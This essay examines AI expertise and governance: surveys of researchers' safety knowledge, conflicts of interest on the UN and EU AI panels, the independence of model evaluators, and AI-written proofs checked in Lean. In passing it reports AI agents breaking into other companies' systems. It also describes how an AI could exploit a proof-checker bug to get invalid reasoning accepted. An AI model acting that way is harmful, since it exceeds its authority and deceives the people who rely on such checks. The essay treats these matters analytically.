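Credentials are another kind of evidence, because they record what other experts thought of someone. They work well in medicine, where a licence covers a defined set of skills. A degree in computer science shows someone can probably program, but reveals little about whether they can test an AI agent for dangerous behaviour. The director can also look for biases and conflicts of interest, such as a payment from the company that sells the system.

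Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculation of when the next eclipse will occur, but she can look at the sky on the day. The software engineer has such a record, since systems he called reliable have either crashed or kept running. The doctor has one too if later biopsies confirmed her readings. But a record is useful only for similar questions. A researcher who has predicted benchmark scores accurately for years has not shown that she can predict what a model will do outside a test.

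Goldman claims only that these methods can sometimes give laypeople good reasons to prefer one expert to another. In AI safety, the director would often have to rely on the weaker kinds of evidence, because the field is young and its practitioners need no licence.

### What AI experts know about AI safety

Even people who build AI models may know little about research on the models' dangers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference. The 111 who replied, about two-thirds of them academics, rated their knowledge of eight ideas from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

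Four of the ideas came from AI safety. Some 47% of the respondents knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Only 23% knew as much about *scalable oversight*, which means ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people. The figure was 21% for *instrumental convergence*, the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their main goal. Just 8% knew much about *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

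Field's abstract wrongly states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. His results show that 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard the term, so the remaining 37% knew at least a little about it. Over 40% of respondents had likewise never heard of, or had only heard the terms for, two standard but more advanced ideas in machine learning. The safety researchers knew slightly less about machine learning than the others.

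People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Some of them presumably reached this view without reading the safety literature.

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, which would account for about 5% of the variation in opinion). The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field gave his respondents short texts to read, including some that argued for taking the risks seriously, and their opinions hardly changed.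 This counts a little against his explanation, though people can't learn much about the research from a short text.

The survey's low response rate is a bigger problem than its sample size. People interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, in which case the true level of knowledge was even lower. The survey also came out in February 2025, well before AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and more researchers may have learned the terms since. Still, it is good evidence that a government can't assume a machine-learning expert is a safety expert.

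### A technical panel or a broad one

While governments were negotiating the UN Panel, Morse, Trager and Lall recommended a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts with no direct ties to industry or government (*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). They wanted its work to be "objective and technocratic rather than political or value-laden", and thought independent scientists would give it credibility. Four working groups of similar size would add expertise on other subjects, such as AI's social effects and its use in poorer countries. Separate councils would let companies and civil society comment. Governments instead chose a single panel of 40 members.

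A mainly technical panel has some advantages. Its members can check one another's work. If Mateen misreads a medical study, the UN Panel has no second physician to notice, but about 30 members could catch a mistake about machine learning. Technical members can also tell when a company's description of its model is implausible, while a lawyer or economist might have to trust it. A small group with a common language can also work quickly, and the evidence dilemma makes speed valuable.

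The case for a broad panel depends on what governments want it to assess. The UN Panel's report covers jobs, schools, human rights and child safety as well as the technology. No member's biography mentions research on labour markets, and a second or third economist might have improved the report's weak passage on employment. Technical experts who write about such subjects have a scientist's authority but only a layperson's knowledge. Douglas's argument about value judgements also supports a broad panel, because people from different fields are more likely to notice a choice that specialists in one field make out of habit.

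The UN Panel has one philosopher and one scholar of children's rights, so it looks interdisciplinary but has hardly anyone who can test what either of them writes. Adding one person from each of ten more disciplines would make this problem worse. It would be better to have two or three people from each of the fields that matter most, even if some subjects had nobody. The Panel can also consult outside experts informally, but this helps only if its members know which questions to ask.

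The EU Panel has a better reason to be technical, since most of its work concerns whether particular models are dangerous. But a model that manipulates its users raises questions that a psychologist could answer better than an expert on computing power. Morse and her colleagues' combination of a technical core and broader working groups would suit the EU's task better than the UN's, because on the UN Panel it would give a committee of computer scientists the final say on research into schools and jobs.

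### AI systems as scientists and authors

The OECD focuses on the tasks a researcher does, and AI systems now do many of them, including running experiments, analysing data and writing papers. If a technician who does a researcher's work counts as a researcher regardless of education, it may seem arbitrary to exclude a machine that does the same work.

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI systems that can carry out research independently should be called neither authors nor scientists. An author must answer for the work, and nobody can hold an AI system morally responsible for its contribution. The scientists who use such a system must therefore supervise it, disclose what it did, and answer questions about the results. UNESCO's definition fits this view well because, although an AI system may be engaged in research, researchers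 must be persons who are also responsible for it.

The argument is stronger for authorship than for the word "scientist". Readers of a paper need someone who can correct an error or explain where a number came from, and a system that its developer may withdraw next year is poorly suited to that role. But calling someone a scientist partly describes what they do, so a person could accept everything Pennock says about responsibility and still find it natural to say that a system discovered something.

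Human authors do not always meet the standard either, as Hardwig's 99 physicists show. But each physicist could answer for part of the work, and the group could investigate a mistake together. If an AI system did most of an experiment and its user did not understand the method, the user could accept blame for an error without being able to explain it.

The dispute over who counts as a scientist may matter more for funding than for titles. The OECD's essay on scientific productivity suggests that if future AI tools can identify causes, funders could come to treat them as something like a "member" of the research team rather than as equipment. Funders would then have to decide how to assess a tool's record alongside those of the grant applicants.

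An AI system could not join the EU Panel under the present rules. Members serve in a personal capacity, declare their interests and sign a commitment to act in the public interest. They may not delegate their responsibilities "to any other person", but the regulation does not mention delegating to AI. It is therefore unclear how much reading and drafting a member could hand over to the kind of AI system the Panel examines.

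## Whether the scientists can be independent of companies and governments

Members of the EU Panel sign declarations of interest so that the public can see who might gain from their findings. Almost every AI expert has an interest to declare. Companies employ many of the leading researchers and fund the work of others. Governments appoint the panels, which work largely from evidence that companies chose to publish. Conflict-of-interest rules can keep company employees off a panel, but they do less to limit government influence and almost nothing to reduce the panels' reliance on evidence selected by companies.

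### Company employees on the panels

Four of the UN Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies, as Oweke pointed out in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The United Nations lists them as Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, who is also a Stanford professor. Other members have ties to companies outside the US. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops language models, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing.

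Resolution 79/325 allows all of this. The UN General Assembly required candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and to keep the disclosures up to date once appointed. It did not disqualify anyone for having such an interest. It excluded UN employees but allowed up to two members from the same organisation, so Google could have had a second seat.

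The EU would have rejected all four, because the European Commission's regulation bars members from working for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during the two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must also declare relevant interests of close family, and the secretariat must publish the declarations. According to the European Commission, the members who are not academics come from public-sector bodies, independent research and civil society.

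The EU has a legal reason to be strict about independence. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, warned in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies would successfully challenge decisions if the panel behind them was not objectively impartial, as had already happened in a pharmaceutical case. A UN report doesn't oblige a company to do anything, so nobody needs to challenge it in court.

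But the EU's ban covers only the term of office, so a member may come straight from a provider and return afterwards. It is also unclear how the ban applies to people who work for evaluators. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before release, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which also tests leading models. Read literally, the rule concerns the expert's own contracts, so one between a provider and the expert's employer might not count. The expert would still have to declare that contract if people could reasonably think it compromised the expert's independence, and the Commission must consider possible conflicts when it assigns tasks. The Panel's rules of procedure have to put these principles into practice, and it would be worth including a duty to abstain from any vote on a client's model.

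### Industry money in research

Academics also depend on companies in ways that a ban on employment would not address. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, describes how this dependence grew. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Companies spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. The company figure includes a great deal of spending that isn't research, so it exaggerates the gap, but universities could not compete on the largest models. In 2024 industry produced nearly 90% of notable new models, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, though academia still produced the most highly cited research.

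These figures show where people work and who builds the models, but not how much university research is funded by companies, which matters more for a panel of professors. Oweke writes that industry funds AI research heavily, and that this skews the field towards commercial uses and away from effects on society.

ICCL argued that companies had spent so much on think tanks and universities that the Commission could not possibly manage the conflicts of interest on its panel. This seems too strong. A professor whose laboratory once received a company grant has a much weaker tie to the company than an employee does, and a panel that excluded both would have few competent candidates left. But the professor may also rely on donated computing power, or have students who hope for jobs at the company, and a ban on company employees would not address either tie.

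### How other bodies handle experts' interests

Scientific bodies in other fields have dealt with company money for decades. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden compare the disclosure rules of the IPCC, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU. The table adds the two AI panels and how each body finds its experts.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | What happens to their declarations |
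|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints it | Members submit them to the UN; the preliminary report contains none |
| EU Panel | The Commission, after an open call | The secretariat publishes them |
| IPCC | Governments nominate candidates and the scientific bureau selects authors | A standing committee reviews them in confidence |
| WHO | WHO staff, usually for a particular meeting or guideline | WHO discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports |
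| EMA | Mostly national drug regulators | EMA puts each expert's form in a searchable public database |

The UN Panel has the weakest safeguards against conflicts of interest. The IPCC also keeps its authors' disclosure forms private, but a committee has read them and can act on them. Governments decide the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy in a plenary of all member states, and the resolution created no such meeting for the UN Panel.

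According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, its members disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, and the UN secretariat does not direct their scientific work. The Panel also explains in its report that members are formally UN "experts on mission", which means they have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. But I doubt many employers would give explicit instructions, and a Google executive on the Panel knows without being told which findings would embarrass Google.

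### Who selects and pays for the UN Panel

Governments and the UN also have interests in what the Panel finds, though company ties get most of the attention. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had independently reviewed the 2,600 candidates. All three belong to the UN system. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel, the Inquirer reported. She also said that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies. Her first complaint is stronger, because the UN has said who reviewed the candidates but not how they compared them.

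The UN's digital office also coordinates the Panel's secretariat. Oweke says governments had not wanted this. They hoped to spread the work across several agencies, because UN agencies compete for mandates and a shrinking pool of donations, and some give governments self-serving advice. The Panel has partly dealt with the problem by having the three people from the United Nations University who help with editing and drafting answer to it on the substance of its texts. The report describes no similar arrangement for the Panel's nine rapporteurs, who come from other parts of the UN.

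Some members have close ties to their own governments. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The only Russian on the Panel is Neznamov, who chairs his country's AI ethics commission and works for a majority state-owned employer. Ukraine is at war with Russia and would probably have objected to any Russian nominee, but Neznamov does have ties to the Russian state. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an AI strategy committee under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu works for Australia's national science agency. A rule against state ties would also exclude Matsuo and Lu, and most candidates from countries where the state pays for nearly all research.

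Yoshua Bengio's links with the British government show how such ties can accumulate. In April 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the research institute he founded. The first reason it gave was his position as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*. He also joined the advisory board of a British funding programme and leads a project it funds. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, accepts that each role could be properly governed, but objects that nobody has shown who checks how the roles fit together. None of this is evidence that the money changed Bengio's views, which he had stated publicly well before 2025. An itemised declaration would at least list his roles in one place.

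The Panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a charitable fund that grew out of the fortune of eBay's founder. The resolution also invites companies to contribute, provided that the UN makes their contributions public, but no company appears among the donors. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN has not published the amounts, any conditions, or the split between cash and in-kind contributions. They also find it awkward that a report on the dangers of concentrated power depends on money from three rich governments and a technology fortune.

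In September, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a job at the company, and how much it matters depends largely on whether the funder still gains when the company does. Readers could judge that if the UN published the declarations.

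### The Umeå proposals

Tucker and colleagues make five proposals. The Panel itself could adopt the three on consensus, records and open disagreement. The other two need the UN Secretariat and member states. One is to publish every member's interests and every donor's terms, and to set up a standing committee that can make members withdraw from topics where they have a conflict of interest. The other is to pool donations, so that no government's money pays for a particular product, and to separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

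The committee is probably the most valuable of these measures. Disclosure leaves readers to work out what a tie means, while a committee can keep a Meta employee from working on the passage about Meta. Pooling funds would help less than it seems to if the same three governments supplied the money, because the Panel would still depend on each of them.

The researchers also briefly disclose their own interests. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and their laboratory receives grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation.

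### Evidence from the companies

Even a panel with no conflicts of interest would depend on companies for evidence. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN Panel warns about developers testing their own systems, but bases many of its claims about AI's capabilities on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. They want the Panel to explain how it corrects for this.

flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* gives an example. The Panel's report has a box on dangerous hacking abilities, which discusses Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026. According to the blog, the claims about Mythos rest on two Anthropic pages and a post from Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's programme for using the model to secure software. The blog calls this a closed circle of self-interested documents.

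The sources were self-interested but not necessarily wrong. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but no clear practical gain in finding them. So Anthropic's account was partly right, and an outside source could have shown the Panel's readers which part. Labelling each claim by its origin would be an easy improvement, but it would not produce outside evidence where none exists, and companies also decide which test results to release.

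### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Outside evaluators could supply some of that evidence, but most need the companies' cooperation. In September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). There are no uniform rules for what counts as "independent", and NPR calls the balance of power between evaluators and companies lopsided.

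Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all models are unsafe. An independent evaluator clears 90% of the safe models and 30% of the unsafe ones, while an evaluator worried about its next contract clears 95% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones. A model cleared by the independent evaluator has a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75% chance of being safe, compared with 0.95/(0.95 + 0.6) ≈ 61% for one cleared by the worried evaluator. Readers who know about the contract can therefore put less trust in the worried evaluator's clearances. Its warnings are still reliable, since about 89% of the models it warns about are unsafe, against 88% for the independent evaluator. But it warns about only 40% of unsafe models instead of 70%, and disclosing the contract does not identify the ones it missed.

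Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed, Jefferson Public Radio reported. A company could then no longer withhold payment, but it could still refuse to give an evaluator access again unless the pool's managers also chose who tested which model.

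Evaluators have written rules for themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum. Its standard, AEF-1, bars the company being tested from controlling the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large loopholes. Its checklist covers staff who work for the provider or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not those who have just left or are about to join. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

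He gives two examples. When METR assessed Anthropic in November, one of its evaluators was discussing a job there. METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, and Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist requires. OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor although Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested in Goodfire in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but it does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator.

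Neither case shows that anyone changed a finding, and the standard's general duty to disclose conflicts might cover some of what the checklist misses. Bak-Coleman's remedy is still easy to defend, because *PNAS* asks only for disclosure, which would exclude nobody. Four years is a long time in this field, and excluding everyone who had worked for an AI company since late 2022 would remove many of the best evaluators.

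The European Commission's AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including freedom from a provider's financial, managerial and operational influence, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Experts from 19 organisations commented on the proposal in July. The Office chose these organisations partly for their experience of evaluating models, so some of them were presumably helping to shape the criteria they will be scored on.

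### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on people inside the company who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

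Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts may be partly true, because someone could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needed to know. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could be true even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, since other employees now know that contact with an evaluator can get them dismissed.

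The case is also relevant to the UN Panel. Its members serve in a personal capacity, but this does not protect them from their employers. Oweke notes that some of the companies concerned have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. A professor with a permanent post can sign an unwelcome finding at much less risk than a company scientist.

### What company scientists know

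Defenders of company scientists reply that these scientists have knowledge nobody else has. According to the UN Panel's report, only a handful of organisations have trained the most advanced models. A professor who has never worked on one may not notice when a published claim about training is implausible. Excluding everyone who has this knowledge could leave a panel independent but without the knowledge to judge such claims.

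The argument is sound in general but applies better to some of the UN Panel's four members than to others. None of them works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya that applies AI to global problems, which is useful experience but has little to do with training the largest models. Barral and Nickel are better examples, but even they could not normally reveal their employers' secrets. Since the Panel's task is to assess existing research, their main advantage is that they can better judge what others have published.

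A panel could instead appoint people who have left the companies. The EU Panel includes Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024. He no longer depends on the company for a salary, but his inside knowledge is becoming outdated.

Current employees could also contribute without making decisions. Bak-Coleman describes how two American heart associations let experts with ties to a drug's maker or a competitor join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. The UN Panel could do something similar in its working groups. Barral, an expert on medical imaging, could explain how Google DeepMind tests its models, then leave the room while the others decide what to write about the results.

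## Judging outputs that a machine can check

A company's stake in a result matters much less if anyone can check the result on their own computer. Mathematics comes closest, because a program can check a proof line by line and reject it if any step fails. Someone still has to make sure the proof proves the right statement, which is harder than it sounds.

### From the Kepler conjecture to Lean

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. It ran to hundreds of pages and relied on long computer calculations that nobody could repeat by hand. After several years, the twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify it and had no energy left to continue. The journal still published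 it in 2005.

It is hard to see which other experts could have done better. Hales and his colleagues instead rewrote the whole argument as a *formal proof*, in which every step follows explicit rules that a program can check, and they finished in 2014. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that the project took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. AI has since made such work far quicker. In September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of code. The proof was based on a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's argument.

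Claude wrote those lines in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. A Lean proof goes through four stages:

1. A person or an AI system defines the objects involved and states the theorem in Lean's language.
2. The author writes the proof as a series of commands, such as one to simplify an expression or to consider two cases separately.
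3. Lean expands the commands into a full proof, in which each step applies a rule of logic, an axiom (a statement that Lean takes as given) or a theorem that someone has already proved.
4. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step of the full proof and confirms that it ends with the theorem as stated.

Lean treats a theorem as a description of a kind of data, and a proof as a program that must produce data of that kind. The kernel's job is therefore much like checking that a program meant to return a date does not return a name.

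The kernel checks a proof in the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that hallucinations are harmless here, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof and the AI system has to try again. He considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past such a small and well-tested program. The main exception is a bug in the kernel. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, told The Indian Express that someone could exploit such a bug to make Lean accept invalid reasoning. An AI system that tries millions of approaches is more likely than a person to stumble on one, but users can protect themselves by running the proof through a second, separately written checker.

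*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) lists several checks outsiders should make before trusting a Lean release. They should compile the code in a clean environment and see which axioms it uses, since an author can add an axiom that assumes the difficult part of the proof. They should also confirm that the formal statement matches the claim people wanted to prove. No program can fully do this last check, because people first express that claim in ordinary language.

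A small example shows how a correct proof can miss the point. A programmer wants to prove that a purchasing agent never spends more than its budget, and she writes this theorem:

for all natural numbers *budget* and *spent*, *budget* − *spent* ≥ 0

Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so Lean defines any subtraction that would go below 0 as 0. If the budget is 3 and the agent spends 5, then 3 − 5 = 0, and 0 ≥ 0 is true. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, whose only step is that every natural number is at least 0. But the theorem *budget* − *spent* ≥ 0 holds however much the agent spends. The programmer should have written *spent* ≤ *budget*. That is not true for all natural numbers, because 5 ≤ 3 is false, so she would have had to prove something about the agent itself.

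Anyone who knows Lean would notice this mistake in a one-line theorem, but it is much harder to notice in a theorem whose terms depend on hundreds of earlier definitions.

### Proofs without a checker

Most AI-written mathematics starts out in ordinary mathematical prose, which Lean can't check. The First Proof project tests how good AI systems are at writing it. Mathematicians contribute problems that came up in their own research and that they have solved but never put online, so a system can't find the answers by searching. *First Proof* (2026) set out the first batch of ten questions in February 2026, and the project published the answers in encrypted form. Everyone then had a week to try the questions.

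The organisers did not grade the attempts. OpenAI published its answers to all ten and, after hearing from experts, estimated that at least five were probably correct. The experts found that one answer OpenAI had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

The second batch, in June, was a proper benchmark. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes four participating systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three that university teams built on publicly available models. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports that two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. It reuses their verdicts to test automatic checking, but leaves out one of the four systems because that system's proofs contained so many errors. The benchmark's ten questions are too few to measure a system's ability precisely. A system that solved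 six could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

The bigger problem with this approach is how much work it takes. If four systems each produced one proof for ten problems, the 40 proofs would need 80 to 120 referee reports, or two to three each. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, which would need 1,444 to 2,166 reports at the same rate. It withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error in one also invalidated the other two. It had formalised the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 in Lean.

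AI systems can also act as referees. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one such system, OSVerify, examined eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems and found a significant mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, OpenAI's models repaired a flawed proof and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof. AI referees are therefore useful for finding errors, but a review that finds none is only weak evidence that a proof is sound.

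A formal proof is better evidence, even if a competitor writes it. In August an OpenAI model found the first example of a group (a basic structure in algebra) that is not *sofic*. Anthropic's Claude then translated the entire proof into Lean, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) attributes the result's acceptance solely to that translation.

### A paper that differs from its Lean code

On 8 September OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The model proved that a smooth fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. The proof took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents, and translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

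A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University showed that the Lean code does not match the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) focuses on one step, where the paper limits the size of one quantity. The paper's limit depends only on a number *B*, but the limit in the Lean code also depends on a second number, *A*, and is reached by a different argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

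The mismatch therefore casts no doubt on the theorem. It matters to mathematicians who read the paper to learn *why* the theorem is true, because the kernel has checked only the code. If they build on the paper's version of that step, they are relying on an argument that Lean has not checked.

### The Yang–Mills committee

Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The theory's predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had shown that the equations define a consistent theory in four dimensions without approximations. Another of the Clay Institute's prize problems is to prove that they do, and that the theory has a *mass gap*, which means that it predicts no massless particles.

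An OpenAI model produced a proof of the first part on 9 September, and the company finished formalising it on 16 October, according to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). OpenAI made the result public ten days later but gave the proof only to a committee of five outside experts. David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong nuclear force, led the committee, and the other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

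The committee accepted the proof on 10 November in Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. It also reports that the committee's members checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They did not have to follow the AI's 1,147-page written proof, and wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" it.

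This was a sensible division of labour, with the kernel checking the steps and the experts checking that the theorem was the right one. The experts were well suited to their task. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) had already used Lean to construct a much simpler quantum field theory, whose particles do not interact, and to prove that it satisfies axioms that Jaffe helped devise. Jaffe had also written the official description of the prize problem with the physicist Edward Witten.

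Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, thinks the committee approved the wrong statement. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes Jaffe and Witten, who rule out "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution to the first half of the prize problem unless the author also proves properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. A proof of weak existence shows, roughly, that a sequence of ever finer approximations has at least one limit, but not what the limit is like. Woit argues that OpenAI has proved only this, so it has not solved that half.

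Jaffe presumably knows what he meant by his own rule, and he sat on the committee that accepted the proof. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Both facts count against Woit, but neither refutes him, since a milestone can fall short of what the rule requires. The way to settle the dispute is to compare the properties that the Lean theorem establishes for the limit with those the prize problem requires. The kernel doesn't help with this, because Woit could accept all million lines and still disagree with the committee.

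Letting five experts see a secret proof was also a poor substitute for publishing it. Between 26 October and 10 November, outsiders knew that OpenAI had announced a theorem but didn't know its exact statement. Within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of it. The committee published the 1,147 pages later in November. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* quotes the committee as saying that this followed "a good deal of controversy".

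An earlier attempt shows why someone has to read the definitions. Washburn (2025), in *New Member*, asked Lean users for feedback on what he described as a 9,250-line proof of both halves of the Yang–Mills problem, with no gaps or added axioms. His final theorem is that some field meets a condition called "is_pure_su3_ym". The name suggests the physicists' theory, but the theorem's meaning depends on how he defined the condition, and he had built his definitions on his own theoretical framework. The mass gap was still an open problem in late November 2026.

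### Machine-checked software

Proof checkers work on programs as well as theorems, since "this program never reads memory it shouldn't" is also a mathematical statement. Such proofs have taken too much work for most developers. Verifying the core of seL4, a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

Kleppmann predicted in 2025 that AI would make proofs of code's correctness vastly cheaper, so that developers could verify much more of their software. He would rather have an AI system prove that its code is correct than have people review it. Someone would still have to fix any bugs first, because code with bugs can't be proved correct.

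A proof can give assurance about every input at once, which ordinary testing can't do. An agent that obeys 1,000 orders in a row may still disobey the next one.

A proof covers only the property stated in its theorem. Suppose a proof shows that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as it runs a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time. The proof does not cover larger inputs or a version that runs several threads, and it does not establish that the program computes the right answers. A sorting program that always returned an empty list could be proved never to crash, and even proved to produce output that is always in order. A government that wanted proofs about the software in hospitals or power stations would first need people who knew what that software had to do.

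### Knowing a result that nobody understands

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and used a computer to check them, which took over 1,000 hours. Philosophers then asked whether anyone can know that a theorem is true if nobody understands the proof.

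Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense, because no mathematician could read it through and follow all of it. People who accept the theorem rely partly on an experiment in which someone ran a program and got a certain result. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a brilliant colleague called Simon so completely that they write "Simon says" in place of a proof. He thought appeals to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

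An AI system that announces a theorem without a formal proof is in Simon's position. With a formal proof, readers don't have to trust the system. Georges Gonthier produced one for the four-colour theorem in 2005, in about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). It is no easier to survey than the original, but readers can rely on a small general-purpose checker that many people have tested, instead of programs that Appel and Haken wrote for this one problem. Readers still rely on an experiment, as Tymoczko argued, but anybody can repeat it.

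The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to someone who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. It is *essentially* opaque if human limits mean that person could never know them all. The Yang–Mills code may be opaque only in the weaker sense. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would finish it in about 350 days. At that rate, the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem would take more than 12 years, and the reader would forget the early lines long before finishing.

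Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque process if the process is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. They were writing about computer simulations. They accepted four kinds of evidence of reliability: tests of the code, agreement between different models, a record of past successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts in the field.

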